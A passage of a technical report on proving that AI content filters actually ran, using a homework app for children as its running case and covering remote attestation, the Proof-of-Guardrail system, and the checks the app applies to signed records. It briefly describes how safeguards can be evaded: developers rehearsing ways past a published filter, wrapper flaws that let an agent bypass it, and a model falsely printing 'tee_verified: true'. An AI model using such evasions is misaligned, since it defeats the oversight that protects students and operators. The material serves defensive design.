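- The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. The app would be the relying party, and would decide whether to show the answer.

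A device can collect evidence about its software in layers as it starts. Code in its read-only memory measures the next program before running it, and that program measures the one after. The chain can continue up to an application such as a filter. Because each program is measured before it starts, the evidence about a modified program doesn't depend on that program's own report.

The verifier also needs to know that the evidence is recent. One method is a signed timestamp, which requires a clock that both sides trust. In another, the verifier sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and the attester includes it in the signed evidence, which shows that the evidence was produced after the nonce was sent. In a third, both sides receive a shared identifier that changes at regular intervals. None of these methods can rule out a change immediately after the attester produces the evidence,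 so Birkholz and colleagues consider evidence fresh if the time since it was produced is acceptably short.

By default, the relying party doesn't accept that the attester complies with its policy. If the homework company followed this rule, its app would treat a filter as inactive until it had evidence that the filter was running.

The general design doesn't define any claims for AI products. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, a draft by Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), proposes some, including hashes of the model and of its input policy. Components with different owners could each sign their own part of a combined token. But the draft's core claims have no field for an output filter or for what happens when a filter fails.

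Models behind a cloud API are harder to attest. For models with private weights, the draft suggests giving the model's identifier and checking it against a statement from the supplier. The app would still have to trust the supplier about which model had answered. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) describes remote attestation of third-party AI components, including those behind APIs, as an open problem.

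*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026) proposes a credential for use when one organisation's program calls another's. The credential lists the versions of the software environment and of the list of functions that the called program may use. The environment signs the credential, so the calling organisation can check it without access to the other organisation's machines.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

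Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied hardware-backed evidence to content filters. They wanted users to be able to detect when a developer claims to run a filter but has skipped or misconfigured it, through dishonesty or carelessness.

Their system uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a machine that protects the code and data inside it. It works in six steps:

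1. The developer publishes a wrapper program that contains the filter and its settings. The agent's inputs, outputs and any tool calls pass through this program.
2. The developer loads the wrapper into the trusted environment, which computes a fingerprint of it, m.
3. The developer loads the agent. The fingerprint doesn't cover the agent, so its system prompt can stay private.
4. A user sends a question, x. The wrapper runs the agent with the filter and produces an answer, r.
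5. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r) and obtains a signed document containing m and d.
6. The user checks the signature, then compares m with the fingerprint of the published wrapper and d with the hash of the question and answer.

m no longer matches if the developer removes the filter from the wrapper, and d no longer matches if somebody changes the answer afterwards. The check detected every change when Jin and colleagues altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the answer in another 100.

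They measured the delay with an agent called OpenClaw on Amazon's cloud. Llama Guard 3 checked content safety in one set of tests, and a tool called Loki checked facts in the other:

| Step | With proof | Without proof | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Writing the answer (safety test) | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
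| Writing the answer (fact test) | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |
| Producing the signed document | 98 ms | None | Not applicable |
| Checking the document | 5 ms | None | Not applicable |

Including the signed document increased the time for a safety-checked answer by 41%, from about 2.5 seconds to 3.5, and for a fact-checked answer by 28%. The average of these increases matches the 34% that Jin and colleagues report, but the figure is approximate because response times varied widely between requests. The researchers also turned off streaming, so a student using such a system would wait the full 3.5 seconds before seeing any text.

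The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent, but the difference for one machine running all month is about $130. A company that already needed large servers would see a smaller relative increase.

### What the proof doesn't cover

In the paper's tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. An unsafe answer could therefore arrive with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues warn that their method "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety".

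They also warn that a dishonest developer can study the published filter and practise getting past it. The wrapper may have a flaw that lets the agent run commands and bypass the filter. They suggest reducing this risk by letting developers add only prompts to the wrapper, not executable code. Users also have to trust Amazon to measure the wrapper correctly.

Another gap in the experiment was that Llama Guard ran on an outside service rather than inside the trusted environment. The proof therefore covered the code that called the service, but not the model that produced the verdict. The service could have used a different model, as some hosts and resellers do, so the proof did not establish that Llama Guard itself ran. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

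The chat demonstration also left the question out of the hash, so a user could confirm that the answer had passed through the wrapper, but not which question had prompted it. The agent's message included the line "tee_verified: true". Any model could write that line without a proof, so users had to request the full signed document and check it themselves.

### Similar systems

*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses trusted hardware to verify a model's results on safety tests, whereas Proof-of-Guardrail verifies that a filter ran. Jin and colleagues consider Proof-of-Guardrail more flexible because a developer can adopt a filter that others have already tested without repeating a full audit. Both depend on the makers of the trusted hardware.

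*KNOX* (2026) attests each step of an agent's run, including the model calls and the decisions about what the agent may do. It ties the agent's permissions to the user's original request, so nobody can later substitute broader ones. This would be useful for a homework helper that could send email, because a malicious web page couldn't add permissions during a run.

Cryptography can also prove, without trusted hardware, that a model ran correctly, but it is much slower. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a method that takes up to 15 minutes to produce one proof for models with up to 13 billion parameters. That is too long for a user to wait for an answer, though an auditor could use such proofs for occasional checks.

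The same review found only one method that customers could use to verify a model without the provider's help, the statistical comparison by Gao, Liang and Guestrin. With about ten samples per prompt, it detected various kinds of altered models with a median success rate of 77.4%. But the comparison can't show whether a separate filter ran.

### Combining claims from several components

The homework helper needs a way to turn several attestations into one decision. Schneider and Trapp designed conditional safety certificates for a similar problem. *Conditional safety certificates in open systems* introduced them for devices and components that connect to each other while in use.

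In one application, a baler from one manufacturer can control the speed of a tractor from another, even if nobody has tested the two together. The baler's safety engineers work out beforehand what the tractor must guarantee for each level of automation. When the farmer connects the machines, software checks the tractor's guarantees and selects the highest level whose conditions hold. If few conditions hold, the baler can still do some work under tight limits.

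The homework company could define three levels of service in the same way. Let A mean that the app has a valid record of a filter checking the answer, and let S mean the same for the search results. The symbol ∧ means "and":

- Answers that use web search: A ∧ S
- Answers without web search: A
- Prewritten messages only: no conditions

If the record for the search results is missing, the app can ask the model to answer again without those results. The student loses some detail but still gets a checked answer. If no valid record exists for the answer either, the app shows a prewritten message.

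People still make the difficult judgements beforehand, such as which conditions are enough for thirteen-year-olds, and the software only checks whether those conditions hold. The check works only if suppliers mean the same thing by a claim such as "checked the answer". AI suppliers don't yet agree on how to describe a filter, whereas makers of farm machinery have a common communication standard to build on.

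### An example record for the homework helper

The following record is an invented illustration. The homework company's gateway has checked an answer about volcanoes and sends this to the app along with the text:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | Answer filter for violence and dangerous activities |
| Version | 4.2.1 |
| Request number | A random number that the app sent with the question |
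| Path | Typed question, final answer, streaming off |
| Text checked | Hash of the complete answer |
| Settings hash | Fingerprint of the thresholds and blocklists in use |
| Result | Ran and allowed the text |
| Failure behaviour | Fails closed |
| Time | December 4, 2026, 16:05:12 UTC |
| Signer | Gateway vendor, key 7 |

Before showing the answer, the app makes these checks:

1. The signature is valid, and the key belongs to a signer that the company has approved for this filter.
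2. The request number is the one the app sent.
3. The hash matches the text that the app is about to show.
4. The path matches the way the app handled the question.
5. The version and settings hash are on the company's approved list.
6. The record is less than 30 seconds old.
7. The filter ran and allowed the text.

The app also has to know how many records to expect. When the homework helper uses web search, the app needs a second record from the filter that checked the search results. Otherwise, the app could accept a valid record for the answer even though no filter had checked the web pages. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) gives a similar example of an AI agent that must collect signed statements before it can release new software. The statements show that the software has passed its tests, a code review and a security scan, and each contains the same identifier. A central service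 verifies the statements and authorises the release only if none is missing.

The app's response depends on which check fails:

| Problem | What the app does |
|---|---|
| The answer's record is missing or stale | Requests one new check, then shows a prewritten message if that fails |
| The search record is missing or stale | Asks the model to answer without web search |
| The filter blocked the answer | Shows the usual message for blocked answers |
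| The answer's hash doesn't match | Withholds the answer and alerts an engineer |
| The settings hash isn't on the list | Withholds the answer and alerts an engineer |

An unfamiliar settings hash will often come from a harmless vendor update. If the vendor doesn't announce updates in advance, the app could suddenly withhold every answer. The contract could require the vendor to send new hashes a few days early, so that the company can test the new settings and add the hashes to its list.

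The failure field is weaker evidence than the rest of the record. The filter worked on this request, so "fails closed" is only the vendor's claim about what would happen during an outage. The engineer still has to test that claim by making the filter unreachable.

### Objections

A valid signature lets the homework company check whether a filter ran, which it needs to know before it can judge how well the filter works. But a useless filter can also have a valid signature, so the company should approve a version and settings hash only after testing that version with those settings. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that the assurance from attested agent tools depends on how carefully somebody evaluated the code before endorsing it. It also warns that tools with valid attestations can still be dangerous when combined.

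Records can also be incomplete. Figuera acknowledges that an agent produces no receipts if it never calls a participating service. The homework app can detect that an answer has no record because the answer has to pass through the app to reach the screen, but it can't do the same for an email sent without its involvement. The company could prevent unrecorded emails by letting only the mail server send email and having that server refuse any request without a valid record.

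Suppliers have understandable reasons to keep their settings private. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attestation can reveal weak software to attackers, and someone who knows a filter's exact threshold may find it easier to stay just below it. A settings hash lets customers detect changes without seeing the settings, but a simple hash may not hide much. If a filter has only three possible thresholds, anyone who knows the format can hash all three and see which matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

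A customer can't tell from a hash, even a well-protected one, whether the settings are suitable. A supplier could show the settings to an independent auditor, who would then approve the hash. This is a reasonable compromise, but the homework company would have to trust the auditor's judgement about what suits children.

Records can expose students too. AARM requires receipts to include the context accumulated by the time of the decision, which for the homework helper could include a student's earlier messages. Storing hashes instead is safer, but someone could guess a short message such as "yes" and confirm the guess by comparing the hashes. Figuera's protocol uses hashes and encrypts each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it.

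The most serious risk may be that attestations create new mistaken beliefs. A parent who saw a "verified" badge in the app would probably think the answers were safe. An engineer could make a similar mistake with a dashboard full of valid records if the company had left a request path off its list. The dashboard should also show how many answers and actions had no record, and the company shouldn't show parents a badge at all.

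### Costs and adoption

Signed records take up little storage. If each record takes one kilobyte and each answer needs two, 100,000 answers a day would produce 200 megabytes. The engineering work is a larger burden, because every supplier on the request path has to produce records in a compatible format, and the homework company has to manage keys, approved versions and expiry times. A mistake in any of these could make the app withhold good answers.

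Declarations are the closest to regular use. In July 2024, the US government's budget office gave federal agencies two years to adopt OSCAL in their cloud security programme, according to Pivot Point Security, a consultancy. The programme covers security controls, so it doesn't require AI suppliers to describe their content filters.

Several companies sell tools for creating AI bills of materials, and Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that says it already uses such lists internally. They still describe practice as "nascent". They want customers and regulators to create demand, but warn that if requirements are introduced before people agree on what the lists should contain, companies could collect data of little use.

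Standards for AI attestations are at an earlier stage. The draft by Messous and colleagues was due to expire in August 2026, and Sokolov's is a personal proposal in which he asks an IETF group whether it is needed. Sokolov tested part of the idea with a software imitation of a security chip, but not the complete system. IETF groups are also working on more general standards. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for a verifier's result. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) covers ways to exchange evidence when two computers open a secure connection. An ordinary secure connection confirms the other computer's name but not what software it is running.

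Proof-of-Guardrail has public code and a working demonstration, but the paper reports no commercial deployment. Figuera notes that services currently have no reason to issue the receipts he proposes. The homework company could give its gateway vendor a reason by asking for signed records when the contract comes up for renewal. It could also start with the filters it runs itself, because it needs no supplier's permission to make its app withhold answers that have no record.
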